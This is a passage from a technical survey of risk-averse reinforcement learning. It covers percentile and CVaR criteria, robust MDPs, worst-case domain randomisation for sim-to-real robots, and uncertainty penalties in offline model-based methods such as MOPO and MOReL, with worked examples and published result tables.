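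The problem becomes easy if the agent knows the transition probabilities and its uncertainty about the rewards is Gaussian. Let x list how often a policy expects to use each action in each state, with discounting. The expected return is then a weighted sum of the unknown rewards, so it is Gaussian too, and its percentile value is:

xᵀμ − Φ⁻¹(1 − δ) √(xᵀΣx)

Here μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the rewards, and Φ⁻¹ is the standard normal quantile function. Finding the best x is a second-order cone program, which standard software solves efficiently.

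The formula has the odd consequence that choosing at random between two equally uncertain options can raise a policy's value. Suppose the taxi must take one of two roads, and it estimates each road's average return at −25, with independent errors of standard deviation 10. At δ = 0.05, always taking the same road has a percentile value of −41.4. Tossing a coin each morning raises the value to −36.6 because the errors in the two estimates partly cancel out, even though the taxi still drives only one poorly known road on any single morning.

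### Robust MDPs and rectangular sets

The standard substitute for the percentile criterion is a robust MDP, in which an imaginary opponent picks the worst transition probabilities from an ambiguity set. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (Behzadian, Russel and colleagues, 2019) describes how to build this set. The agent draws many models from its posterior and computes the average transition probabilities for each state and action. Around each average it puts a ball just large enough to contain the required share of the samples. A common distance measure is the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute differences between two lists of probabilities.

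The agent then solves the robust version of the usual recursion:

V(s) = max over a: min over p in P(s, a): Σ p(s′) [r(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′)]

P(s, a) is the ambiguity set for action a in state s. This works because the sets are rectangular, meaning the opponent's choice for one state and action doesn't restrict its choices elsewhere. Without a condition like this, solving robust MDPs is NP-hard as well.

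The value at the starting state is a lower bound on the policy's true expected return, with posterior probability at least 1 − δ. This holds because the agent built the ambiguity set to contain the true model with that probability, and if the set does contain it, the policy's expected return under the true model can't be lower than the worst return in the set.

The bound is usually loose because rectangularity lets the opponent choose the worst value for every parameter at once. Suppose a route has ten roads, and the taxi's estimate of each road's average time is 5 minutes, with an independent standard deviation of 1 minute. The average time for the whole route is then below 55.2 minutes with 95 per cent probability. To be 95 per cent sure that ten separate limits all hold, the taxi would typically require each to hold with probability 99.5 per cent. Each limit is then about 7.6 minutes,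 and the ten add up to 76. If a common cause, such as ice, makes all the errors move together, the true 95 per cent limit for the whole route is 66 minutes, so the separate limits overstate it by less.

Behzadian and colleagues found that the shape of a set matters more than its volume. They define a set's span as the largest difference in expected value between any two of its members, and prove that the lower bound falls below the best percentile value by at most the largest span divided by 1 − γ. They therefore give each outcome its own weight in the distance, to make the set narrow in the directions that affect the return.

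Setting δ to zero still leaves the problem of choosing a set. With a Dirichlet prior, no list of probabilities is impossible, so in the worst case disaster is certain, whatever the data. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* reports that Bertuccelli and colleagues instead used a small set of models around the posterior mean, and that these models move closer to the mean as data accumulate.

### An outcome nobody has seen

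*Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lobo, Zick and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the looseness with a one-step example. An action has three possible outcomes, with rewards of 0.25, 0.25 and −1, and the posterior over their probabilities is Dirichlet(10, 10, 1). An agent would have this posterior if it started with a count of one for each outcome, then saw each of the first two nine times and never saw the third. A point-estimate model fitted to those eighteen observations would give the third outcome zero probability and predict a return of 0.25.

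If p is the probability of the bad outcome, the expected return is 0.25 − 1.25p. The posterior for p is a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 20. Its mean is 1/21, which gives an average return of 0.190. The probability that p exceeds x is (1 − x)²⁰, which equals 0.2 when x is about 0.077. The exact percentile value at δ = 0.2 is therefore about 0.153.

Lobo and colleagues' ambiguity set contains every list of probabilities within an L1 distance of 0.277 of the average. The opponent moves about 0.14 of probability from one of the good outcomes to the bad one, which lowers the expected return to 0.025.

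The next table compares the two papers' published answers for this example with the exact ones. The last column, calculated from the beta distribution, gives the posterior probability that the true expected return is at least the stated value.

| Calculation | Expected return | Probability of at least this |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean | 0.190 | 62% |
| Percentile printed by Lobo and colleagues | 0.17 | 73% |
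| Weighted set, Behzadian and colleagues | 0.16 | 78% |
| Exact percentile | 0.153 | 80% |
| Unweighted set, Lobo and colleagues | 0.025 | 98% |
| Unweighted set, Behzadian and colleagues | −0.06 | 99.7% |

The unweighted sets give far more certainty than the 80 per cent the designer asked for, which makes the agent's guaranteed return much lower. Most of their size comes from uncertainty that doesn't affect the return. The posterior standard deviation is 0.107 for each good outcome and only 0.045 for the bad one, and an error that swaps one good outcome for the other leaves the return unchanged. The ball has to be large enough to include those harmless errors, and the opponent can then use the whole radius for the harmful one. The 0.16 for the weighted set is slightly too high to be a valid 80 per cent bound, probably because it was calculated from a finite number of samples.

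Even the exact answer depends heavily on the prior, because the data don't show how the bad outcomes occur. If the agent had started with counts of 0.1 instead of 1, the same eighteen observations would give a percentile value of about 0.245, almost as high as the point estimate. The percentile criterion gives weight to an unobserved danger only if somebody listed it as a possible outcome and chose a prior that gives it non-negligible probability.

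### Taking the percentile at each step

Lobo and colleagues' own method does without an explicit ambiguity set. At every state, the agent computes the value of each action under each posterior sample and keeps the α-quantile:

V(s) = max over a: VaR_α over models of Σ p(s′) [r(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′)]

The three-outcome example has only one step, so this method gives the exact percentile of 0.153 if α = δ and the agent draws enough samples. Over many steps it gives a lower bound. To keep an overall confidence of 1 − δ in an environment with S states, the agent must set α to δ/S. With 50 states and δ = 0.05, the agent must plan for the worst one in a thousand models at every state, so the method still adds up many pessimistic guesses.

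It is less pessimistic than a ball around the average because it considers only errors that lower the value of the action being evaluated. Lobo and colleagues prove that, with plenty of data and at the same confidence level, any set built to contain the true probabilities is wider in at least one direction, by a factor that grows roughly as the square root of the number of states. At 95 per cent confidence, the factor is about 1.9 for five states and 5 for fifty.

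They tested the method on a swimmer in a river, a shop's inventory, and two versions of a pest-control problem that differ in the number of posterior samples. The table gives the 5th percentile of expected returns on test models.

| Method | River | Inventory | Pests, small version | Pests, main version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VaR at each step | 68.5 | 458.0 | −3,102 | −4,577 |
| Weighted L1 sets | 67.9 | 454.1 | −5,290 | −5,408 |
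| Unweighted L1 sets | 67.3 | 369.7 | −5,615 | −6,013 |
| Average over models | 61.8 | 460.6 | −3,647 | −6,933 |
| Sets from Hoeffding's inequality | 51.5 | 0.0 | −8,648 | −9,127 |

The advantage over the weighted sets is clear only in the pest-control problems, because the differences in the other two problems are within the margins of error. Averaging over models, which offers no protection against a bad model, did best on the inventory problem. At δ = 0.3, it also beat the VaR method on the river problem and the main pest-control problem. Sets from Hoeffding's inequality need no prior, but they were so large here that the resulting inventory policy earned nothing.

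All the test models came from the same posterior as the training models, so the results don't show what happens when the agent's beliefs are wrong. The same is true of Rigter and colleagues' experiments. Lobo and colleagues point out a different limitation, that their method ignores correlations between errors in different states. They suggest that using CVaR at each step might fix this.

### Limits on cost

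A designer may want to limit the chance of a crash separately from the reward. A chance constraint over the model's parameters does this by requiring:

P(E[C | M, π] ≤ d) ≥ 1 − δ

Suppose a taxi may crash on at most 3 per cent of drives on average. The uncertain route has a crash chance of either 0 or 25 per cent, and the posterior probability of the higher value is 10 per cent, so the mean crash chance is 2.5 per cent. A taxi that checks only the mean accepts the route, but one that must meet the limit with 95 per cent probability rejects it, because the route has a 10 per cent chance of exceeding the limit.

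*Goal-driven Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Robust Decision-Making Under Model Uncertainty* (2026) discusses the same choice for decisions outside MDPs. It notes that checking a constraint at the posterior mean is easy but doesn't control the probability of a violation. Its alternative is to choose a set of sampled parameter values that covers enough of the posterior and require the decision to satisfy the constraint for every value in the set. Like an ambiguity set, a set of samples fixed in advance can rule out decisions that fail for some values in it but would still have met the original limit on the probability of violation.

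The probability in a "chance constraint" can also describe randomness within a single environment. In *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026), the agent doesn't know the transition probabilities, but the constraint's probability is over runs in the true environment. If the constraint allows crashes in at most 5 per cent of runs, the uncertain route satisfies it in the harmless environment and violates it in the dangerous one. A designer who cares about both kinds of uncertainty could nest the constraints by requiring a 95 per cent posterior probability that at most 5 per cent of runs include a crash. All of these constraints apply to the finished policy, so they don't limit the harm an agent does while it collects its data.

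### Averaging the worst models

The percentile criterion is a VaR, so it does not depend on how low the expected returns are in the models it excludes. At δ = 0.15, the uncertain route has a percentile value of 10, because the dangerous model's probability of 0.1 is below δ. Soft-robust methods replace VaR with a measure such as the CVaR of the models' expected returns. At the same level, the uncertain route's CVaR is −6.7, so the taxi takes the safe route.

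Chen and Bowling proposed a practical version, k-of-N, in 2012. The agent draws N models from the posterior and judges a policy by its average over the k models in which it does worst. On the uncertain route, the worst of 20 models gives −12.0 on average and the worst five of 100 give −14.8, while the exact CVaR at 0.05 is −15. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* describes the procedure as a two-player game with hidden information, which an existing algorithm, counterfactual regret minimisation, can solve efficiently.

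Later work replaces the posterior with an ensemble of neural networks. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) describes a version that samples N reward models and updates the policy on the k worst. With k = N the agent is risk-neutral, and a smaller k with a larger N makes it more cautious. Like other ensemble methods, this one misses any danger that all the networks fail to predict. A designer can also apply CVaR to the settings of a simulator during training.

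Most of these methods assume that the agent's goal is a high average return within each model. *Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions* warns that a designer can't simply apply them to a different goal. Robust and Bayesian methods typically rely on a recursion from state to state, and a general loss on the whole run can invalidate it. A designer who also wants to protect the agent from bad luck within each model may therefore need to change the algorithm as well as the objective.

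## Training on the worst cases of a varied simulator

Robots often learn to walk or fly in a simulator, where a fall does no damage. A policy that works there can still fail on the real robot, which may be heavier or have slower motors than the designer assumed. Roboticists call this difference between the simulator and reality the reality gap. Much of the uncertainty about it is epistemic, because the robot's mass, for example, has one true value that the designer doesn't know exactly.

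The designer can express this ignorance as a range of values for each parameter. For a four-legged robot, *Unified Locomotion Transformer with Simultaneous Sim-to-Real Transfer for Quadrupeds* (2025) uses payloads of 0 to 5 kilograms, friction between 0.7 and 1.3 times its usual value, and delays of up to 15 milliseconds. Domain randomisation draws new values from such ranges during training and trains the policy to maximise its average return across those values. A risk-averse designer can instead train on the simulators in which the policy does worst.

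### The EPOpt algorithm

Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016), in *EPOpt*, chose a soft-robust objective for this. If p is the list of physical parameters and Z the return, they maximise:

CVaR_ε over p of E[Z | p]

This is the average return in the worst fraction ε of simulators. The algorithm approximates it by repeating four steps:

1. Draw 240 sets of parameters from the current distribution.
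2. Run the policy once with each set, for up to 1,000 time steps.
3. Keep the worst fraction ε of the runs. At ε = 0.1, that leaves 24.
4. Update the policy on those runs with a standard policy gradient method.

A small ε made learning unstable at the start, because the policy needs some successful runs to learn from. When comparing values of ε, Rajeswaran and colleagues therefore used all the runs for the first 100 updates, then applied the chosen ε for the next 100.

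The agent can then try the policy in the target environment and revise the distribution by Bayes' rule. It samples many candidate parameter sets and gives each a weight:

weight(p) ∝ P(observed run | p) × prior(p) / sampling density(p)

The division corrects for how often the program samples each region. The agent fits a new distribution to the weighted candidates and trains again.

### The hopper and the half-cheetah

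Rajeswaran and colleagues tested EPOpt on two simulated robots that move in a vertical plane, a one-legged hopper and a two-legged "half-cheetah". They drew the parameters from bell curves with these means and limits:

| Parameter | Hopper | Half-cheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Mass | 6 (3 to 9) | 6 (3 to 9) |
| Ground friction | 2.0 (1.5 to 2.5) | 0.5 (0.3 to 0.7) |
| Joint damping | 2.5 (1.0 to 4.0) | 1.5 (0.5 to 2.5) |
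| Joint inertia | 1.0 (0.5 to 1.5) | 0.125 (0.05 to 0.2) |

In a first test that varied only the hopper's torso mass, hoppers running policies trained at a single mass fell over when the mass changed slightly. EPOpt with ε = 0.1 worked across almost the whole range of masses. The next table gives the hopper's returns when all four parameters varied. A return of 2,500 roughly means the hopper reached the end of the run without falling.

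| Training | Mean | 5th percentile | 10th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One simulator, mean parameters | 1,710 | 352 | 414 | 1,323 |
| Varied simulators, ε = 1 | 3,224 | 1,198 | 1,354 | 3,461 |
| Varied simulators, ε = 0.5 | 3,122 | 984 | 1,196 | 3,430 |
| Varied simulators, ε = 0.1 | 3,063 | 1,618 | 2,848 | 3,286 |
| Varied simulators, ε = 0.05 | 2,889 | 1,662 | 2,633 | 2,939 |

The whole gain in mean return came from varying the simulator. Training on the worst tenth of runs (ε = 0.1) then doubled the 10th percentile and lowered the mean return by only 5 per cent. Lowering ε to 0.05 reduced the mean return further and gave almost no extra protection. On the half-cheetah, the policy trained with ε = 0.1 also did well throughout the range.

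Rajeswaran and colleagues also trained a policy with the hopper's torso mass fixed at 6, varying only the other three parameters, and then tested it at other masses. The policy still coped with a broad range of masses, though a narrower one than when mass had also varied in training. Perhaps changes in friction and inertia require some of the same corrections as a change in mass. This result is mild evidence of robustness to effects the simulator omits, since a different mass differs much less from the training conditions than an environment outside every candidate model.

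In the adaptation test, the target's mass and friction were far from the values that were likely under the agent's prior. The hopper could cross the ground without falling after five runs in the target, and had a good policy after eleven. Learning from scratch in the target would have taken more than 20,000 runs. But the target was another simulator. On a real robot, the early runs would use a policy trained on the wrong distribution, and the robot could fall. The method also works poorly if the prior gives the true parameters a very low probability, and it needs more computation as the number of parameters grows.

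### Bad parameters or bad luck

EPOpt's objective ranks simulators by their average returns, but the algorithm ranks single runs. If luck affects the return, some of the worst runs will be unlucky ones in easy simulators.

Suppose a robot trains on floors of which 90 per cent are dry and 10 per cent icy. It always scores 40 on ice. On a dry floor it scores 100, except in the one run in ten when a random push knocks it over and it scores 0. A thousand runs would typically include 100 on ice and 90 falls on dry floors. At ε = 0.1, the algorithm keeps the worst 100 runs, which are all 90 falls and only 10 of the icy runs. Nine-tenths of the training data then come from falls on dry floors, even though the robot averages 90 on dry floors and 40 on ice.

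Selecting single runs optimises the CVaR of the mixed distribution, which is 4 in this example, while the CVaR over the floors' expected returns is 40. Either can be a sensible goal. Rigter notes that ignoring luck is natural when a policy will run many times in the same environment, because good and bad runs average out. If one push could wreck the robot, the designer should account for the pushes as well as the ice.

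The difference was probably small for the trained hopper. Its returns within one simulator varied mainly because of its starting position, and their 10th percentile was close to their mean.

To separate bad parameters from bad luck, the designer can run the policy several times with each parameter setting and rank the settings by their averages. With four runs per floor, a dry floor averages less than 40 only if pushes ruin at least three of the runs, which happens 0.37 per cent of the time. Icy floors then make up about 97 per cent of the worst tenth. This takes four times as many runs for the same number of floors, or allows a quarter as many floors for the same computation.

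*Train Hard, Fight Easy* (Greenberg, Chechik and colleagues, 2023) describes this procedure for policies that adapt to each new setting from experience, and proves that it also removes a bias from policy gradients. Changing the policy can change how often falls happen but not how often a floor is icy, so the worst settings keep the same total probability during an update, while the worst runs do not. When training uses the worst runs instead of the worst settings, a poorly chosen baseline (the typical return that the algorithm subtracts to reduce noise) can reverse the direction of the update.

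Discarding runs wastes data, though, and at α = 0.05 the agent discards 95 per cent of it. In six half-cheetah tasks, a version of the method failed to learn. When the robot's mass varied, this version's CVaR was 38, compared with 1,072 for an ordinary agent. Greenberg and colleagues suspect that too little data remained for each update. They ran each setting only once in these experiments, so they did not test the benefit of averaging.

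RoML instead samples difficult settings more often and trains on every run. It raised the CVaR in that task to 1,259 and improved on the ordinary agent in all 18 comparisons. RoML needs control over the training settings and a suitable family of distributions to sample from. If the distributions can have only one peak, for example, RoML can't concentrate on very light and very heavy robots at once.

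### Uniform randomisation and online identification

Domain randomisation can close much of the reality gap even without selection. In *One Net to Rule Them All*, Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (2025) trained racing-drone policies in simulation, varying the parameters uniformly by up to 0, 10, 20 or 30 per cent around measured values. They then flew two real drones with each policy, three times for 12 seconds.

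| Variation in training | Gates passed, small drone | Mean speed, small drone (m/s) | Gates passed, large drone | Mean speed, large drone (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5–7 | 6.5–6.6 | 8–13 | 7.0–7.5 |
| 10% | 38–39 | 7.1 | 46–47 | 8.6–8.7 |
| 20% | 35–36 | 6.5–6.6 | 48–49 | 8.1–8.2 |
| 30% | 37 | 6.3–6.4 | 41–42 | 7.0 |

The policies trained without variation earned the highest rewards in simulation but failed in reality. Policies trained for one drone crashed in almost every simulated run with the other, even at 30 per cent variation, because the two parameter ranges did not overlap. A policy trained on ranges wide enough to cover both drones flew both.

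But averaging over simulators can hide a danger, just as the taxi's mean crash chance hid the dangerous model. *SPiDR* (2025) warns that a policy can satisfy a limit on average cost in simulation and still violate it on the real system.

A robot could also identify its parameters while it moves. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) describes how Rapid Motor Adaptation (RMA) trains a network to summarise the robot's dynamics, using information available only in the simulator. According to *Physical AI* (2026), RMA then infers the current conditions on the real robot without retraining the policy. Such a robot can walk briskly on dry floors and carefully on ice, whereas EPOpt's policy receives no estimate of the parameters and so needs behaviour that works for all of them.

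Identification fails when different parameters produce the same motion, as *Physical AI* also points out. If the robot's mass and motor strength both double, it accelerates exactly as before. Its movements don't reveal the change, even though the heavier robot would hit a pedestrian harder.

Experimental results for identification are mixed. Ferede and colleagues gave drone policies their recent history, or even the true parameters, and found no clear improvement in simulation. They were surprised and suggest that longer training might help. *IDEA* (2026) describes a method that makes each action have the same effect on the real robots as in simulation. In tasks with several robots, this method transferred more successfully than RMA or domain randomisation.

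### Caution on a ramp, in grass and at a table

Zeng and Dixit (2025), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, tested risk aversion on a real four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2. They maximised average return while keeping the CVaR of single runs above a threshold, so the worst runs could reflect unfavourable parameters, chance, or both. They trained in simulation on flat ground, with varied joint settings and noisy sensors. The tests added a ramp and artificial grass with soft cones hidden under it.

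| Policy | Success on ramp | Reward per second on ramp | Success on grass | Reward per second on grass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.05 | 55% | 0.95 | 85% | 1.01 |
| α = 0.25 | 70% | 1.32 | 60% | 1.14 |
| PPO | 30% | 1.18 | 55% | 1.09 |

Some risk aversion clearly helped on the ramp. The most cautious policy stayed upright best on grass, but it took short steps and failed to climb the ramp in 30 per cent of trials. The samples are small. Zeng and Dixit report 15 trials per setting, although percentages such as 55 and 85 fit 20 trials better.

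Since no single α was best everywhere, they added a program that tries the policies in turn and picks whichever earns the most reward more and more often. On flat ground and on the ramp, it found the policy with the highest reward within about two minutes. On grass it rejected the α = 0.05 policy, the one least likely to fall. Zeng and Dixit acknowledge that the program overlooks safer policies with lower rewards.

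Pessimism did even worse in a simulated task where a robot pushes a T-shaped block across a table. In *On Surprising Effects of Risk-Aware Domain Randomization for Contact-Rich Sampling-based Predictive Control*, Esteban, Li and colleagues (2026) scored each candidate plan by its average, highest or lowest cost across varied simulators. Choosing plans by their highest cost generally gave the poorest results, and choosing by their lowest cost gave the best or nearly the best.

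Esteban and colleagues think this happens because useful contact with the block is hard to find. A plan with a cost of 1, 8 or 9, depending on the simulator, may sometimes reach the block, while a plan with a cost of 4 in every simulator may achieve little. The pessimistic planner picks the second plan and often stalls, while the optimistic planner tries the first and can replan moments later. But the cost function didn't penalize accidents, so the experiment provides little evidence about tasks where a failed attempt does damage. They tested one task, with 20 simulated trials per setting, and call their results extremely preliminary.

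Results also depend on how the hard cases are made. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains on generated runs that are difficult but plausible. In most of its simulated tests with altered physics, this method outperformed domain randomisation, training against the worst dynamics, and a CVaR constraint.

### How wide the range should be

Training on the worst simulators, like any use of CVaR, ignores cases the distribution leaves out, such as a 12-kilogram robot when the mass range stops at 9. *Physical AI* notes that automatic methods for adjusting the ranges have the same limitation, because they vary only the parameters that somebody selected. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) says that, in practice, the real system should lie within or near the training variations.

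Too wide a range especially harms a method that trains on the tail. Suppose the robot's true mass is 6 kilograms and heavier robots always do worse. If the simulated masses are spread evenly from 3 to 9 kilograms, the robots in the worst tenth of simulators weigh between 8.4 and 9. If the designer extends the range to 21 to be safe, they weigh between 19.2 and 21, and the policy trains only on robots with more than three times the true mass. It may learn to move very slowly, or learn nothing if no policy could move a robot that heavy.

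Wide ranges make a policy timid even when training doesn't select the worst cases. In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026), a humanoid's error in following a commanded forward speed was 0.35 metres per second after training on narrow ranges, 0.20 on intermediate ones and 0.27 on wide ones. Unrealistic combinations of parameters also matter. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* advises designers to measure what they can, randomise only what remains uncertain, and preserve the links between parameters. *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) starts with no variation and widens the ranges as the robot succeeds, so that it learns to walk before it meets the hard cases. This makes wide ranges easier to learn from, but the final policy still has to cope with the full ranges.

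Real data can show that a simulator's range of variation is too narrow. In *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025), engineers recorded ten runs of a safe default policy on a four-legged ANYmal-D robot, then measured how much the members of an ensemble trained in simulation disagreed about the data. When the simulator varied the robot's added mass by only 1 kilogram either way, disagreement exceeded the limit and blocked deployment, although the new policy walked stably in simulation. A later version passed the check and completed 60-second trials on concrete, carpet and terrazzo without failure. The trials are evidence that the approved policy was safe on ordinary floors, but they can't show that the blocked one would have failed.

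## Penalties for model disagreement when learning from fixed data

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy from a fixed record of past behaviour, such as a hospital's treatment records or a taxi fleet's logs. It is useful when the designer has no simulator, and the agent can't try out any actions until training is over. Model-based methods first fit an ensemble of dynamics models, which are networks that predict the next state and reward after each action. They then train a policy on runs generated by these models, usually subtracting a penalty from the reward wherever the models seem unreliable.

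### How planning magnifies model errors

Suppose a taxi can choose among 100 roads that each take 25 minutes on average, a return of −25, and its model's estimates of these returns have independent errors with a standard deviation of 5 minutes. The errors average out to zero across the roads, but the taxi picks the road with the highest estimate, which will typically be about −12.5, so it expects a journey half as long as the real one. Driving the road would soon correct the estimate, but a taxi that learns only from fixed data can't collect that evidence.

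Over many steps, a policy can combine several such errors and reach states unlike any in the record, where the model is even less accurate. Researchers call this model exploitation. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, counter it by changing the reward:

r̃(s, a) = r̂(s, a) − λ u(s, a)

Here r̂ is the predicted reward, u estimates the model's error, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. If u is never smaller than the true error and λ is large enough, a policy's penalised return in the model is a lower bound on its true expected return. Let J(π) be the true expected return of policy π, and ε(π) the total discounted u along its imaginary runs. Yu and colleagues prove that the policy π̂ with the highest penalised return satisfies:

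J(π̂) ≥ max over π: { J(π) − 2λ ε(π) }

The factor of 2 appears because the model may underestimate π's return by up to λε(π), and the penalty subtracts λε(π) again. If one policy has a true return of 100 and 2λε = 10, and another has a true return of 120 and 2λε = 50, the agent's true return is at least 90, the larger of 100 − 10 and 120 − 50. The policy that collected the data should have a small ε, so the agent should do at least nearly as well as that policy.

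A strict penalty would be severe. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, a state's value can range from 0 to 100. Misplacing 1 per cent of the probability could then change the expected return by 0.99, almost the largest reward available in one step. The true error is also unknown, so practical methods replace u with an estimate from the ensemble and tune λ by trial and error, which removes the guarantee.

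### Three penalties that can disagree

Each ensemble member i predicts a normal distribution for the next state, with mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ. MOPO's penalty is the largest standard deviation that any member predicts:

u = max over i: ‖σᵢ(s, a)‖

Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, use the largest distance between two members' means:

u = max over i, j: ‖μᵢ(s, a) − μⱼ(s, a)‖

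The ensemble variance adds both sources of spread, as in the law of total variance. For K members and a single state variable, with μ̄ as the average of the means, it is:

u = (1/K) Σ (σᵢ² + μᵢ²) − μ̄²

The table compares the three penalties for an ensemble of two, where N(0, 1) is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.

| Members' predictions | MOPO | MOReL | Ensemble variance |
|---|---|---|---|
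| Both N(0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| N(−2, 0.01) and N(2, 0.01) | 0.1 | 4 | 4.01 |
| Both N(0, 4.01) | 2.0 | 0 | 4.01 |

MOPO penalises the agreed N(0, 1) forecast ten times as much as the two confident but contradictory forecasts. MOReL and the ensemble variance both penalise the contradictory pair more. However, the ensemble variance can be just as large when the models agree that the outcome is very noisy, as the last row shows.

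MOReL treats an action as unknown if the distance between the models' mean predictions exceeds a threshold. The imaginary run then moves to a state called HALT, where it stays and collects a large negative reward. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes MOReL as truncating runs and MOPO as adding negative bonuses. Yu and colleagues prefer MOPO's gradual penalty because it allows a policy to take a few uncertain steps and then return to familiar states.

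### How well the penalties track real errors

Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared these penalties on the simulated half-cheetah and hopper. They first tested whether the penalties were high where a model trained on one dataset made large errors on others. For a harder test, they trained policies without any penalty and kept the five whose returns the model overestimated most. They then replayed each imaginary step in the real simulator to measure the model's error.

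The table gives rank correlations between penalty and error. A value of 1 would mean that larger penalties always go with larger errors.

| Penalty | Half-cheetah, other datasets | Hopper, other datasets | Half-cheetah, exploited model | Hopper, exploited model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOPO | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| MOReL | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
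| Variance of log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.50 |

The ensemble standard deviation did best, but only by a little. MOPO's penalty performed surprisingly well for a measure that ignores disagreement, probably because these simulators are deterministic. There is no randomness for an ensemble member to learn, so any spread it predicts reflects its own poor fit. In a random environment, MOPO's penalty would also discourage actions whose odds the agent has learned well, even if the agent's only goal is a high average return.

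All the penalties in the table were less reliable on the half-cheetah once a policy had exploited the model, which is when the agent needs them most. Lu and colleagues also tested whether the penalties could detect steps with large model errors. The ensemble penalties were higher for a step with an error in the worst tenth than for an ordinary step about 90 per cent of the time. For the worst 1 per cent of errors, though, their average precision was only about 0.26, so most steps flagged at a typical threshold would be false alarms.

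The penalties were worse at detecting distance from the data. Models in an ensemble can agree even far from their training data, sometimes correctly, because the same physics applies there. This agreement lets a policy improve on the recorded behaviour, but it is dangerous if an unfamiliar situation contains a hazard that every model has missed, because a shared error produces no disagreement to penalise.

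### How much the settings matter

In its first results, MOPO did worse than imitating the data on a hopper dataset that mixed a million steps from a fully trained policy with a million from a weaker one. On a scale where an expert scores 100, imitation scored 111.9 and MOPO scored 23.7. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) likewise reports that MOPO often fails to recover expert performance present in the data.

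Lu and colleagues raised MOPO's score on this dataset from 24.9 in their own code to 105.8 without changing the type of penalty. They used twelve models, a penalty weight of 39 instead of 1, and imaginary runs of 43 steps instead of 5. Long runs worked because errors tended to come in brief spikes, after which predictions could become accurate again, so a penalty that detects the spikes makes the rest of the run usable.

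Across twelve datasets, this kind of tuning raised the average score from 34.2 to 65.2. The selected settings used an ensemble standard deviation or variance for nine datasets and MOPO's penalty for the other three. Some of this gain may be unavailable in practice, because the tuning presumably involved comparing policies by running them in the test environment, which an offline agent can't do. A more realistic test used the ensemble standard deviation, 20-step runs and one rule for adjusting the penalty weight on every dataset. It averaged 49.0, still well above MOPO.

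These differences make it hard to credit any one idea for a method's success. MOReL's average score of 64.4 came from a newer version of the data with better hopper runs. Lu and colleagues also found that MOReL's released code lacked the HALT state that is central to the published method. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats these components as interchangeable. Its framework can combine MOReL's early stopping and MOPO's penalty with the policy update from COMBO, a later method built on MOPO.

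### One risk measure for both uncertainties

A penalty for uncertainty in the predicted state applies whether or not that uncertainty could affect the return. *One Risk to Rule Them All* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2022) instead applies a risk measure to the value of the next state. Its algorithm, 1R2R, pools the ensemble's predictions into one distribution at every step, then shifts the probabilities towards outcomes with low values. The policy trains on these pessimistic outcomes with no separate penalty.

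To see how this covers both uncertainties, suppose each member predicts a normal distribution with standard deviation σ_A, and the members' means vary with standard deviation σ_E. If the next state's value changes by b for each unit of change in the state, the variance of that value is b²(σ_A² + σ_E²). With CVaR as the risk measure, the value falls below its mean by:

|b| × k(α) × √(σ_A² + σ_E²)

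The factor k(α), which is about 1.75 at α = 0.1, also appears in the pessimism of Bayesian risk MDPs. When b is zero, the uncertainty doesn't matter and adds no penalty, whereas MOPO and MOReL would still penalise it.

The formula also shows a weakness of 1R2R, which is that the agent is less sensitive to missing data where it already expects a lot of randomness. With b = 1, ignorance of σ_E = 3 lowers the value by 5.3 if outcomes are otherwise predictable, but by only another 0.8 if they already have σ_A = 10.

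Rigter and colleagues illustrate the method with a one-step problem in which the action is a number and the reward equals the next state. An agent that maximised the average predicted reward chose 1, which was outside the data. Within the data, 0.4 had the best average but a wide spread of outcomes. Maximising CVaR at α = 0.1 favoured −0.35, which the data covered well and which had less variable outcomes.

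Earlier risk-averse offline methods handled the two uncertainties separately. ORAAC and CODAC learn a return distribution so that the agent can avoid actions that might turn out badly by chance. ORAAC keeps the agent near its data by restricting the policy, and CODAC does so by lowering the estimated value of unfamiliar actions. Rigter and colleagues report that 1R2R outperformed existing methods on risk-averse objectives in stochastic tasks and performed strongly on deterministic benchmarks. They conclude that risk aversion alone can keep a policy close enough to its data.

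A single measure is simpler to use, but it ties together caution about ignorance and caution about known randomness, which a designer may want to set independently. Rigter also developed RAMBO, which trains the dynamics model to produce bad outcomes for actions outside the data. This discourages actions whose effects are poorly known, but RAMBO still maximises the average return, so it does not penalise known randomness. Löhr and colleagues offer two settings, one for how much of the bad tail to count and one for how implausible a distribution must be before the agent ignores it.

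Their classifier also measures ignorance without an ensemble, by counting similar training examples. The set of plausible distributions has a radius of ln(1/c)/e, where e is the weighted count and c is the plausibility cut-off. At c = 0.15, the radius is 0.19 with ten similar examples and 0.0019 with a thousand. The count measures coverage more directly than disagreement does. But the classifier judges similarity by a network's learned features, and Lu and colleagues warn that networks can map very different inputs to nearby features.

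### Is pessimism necessary?

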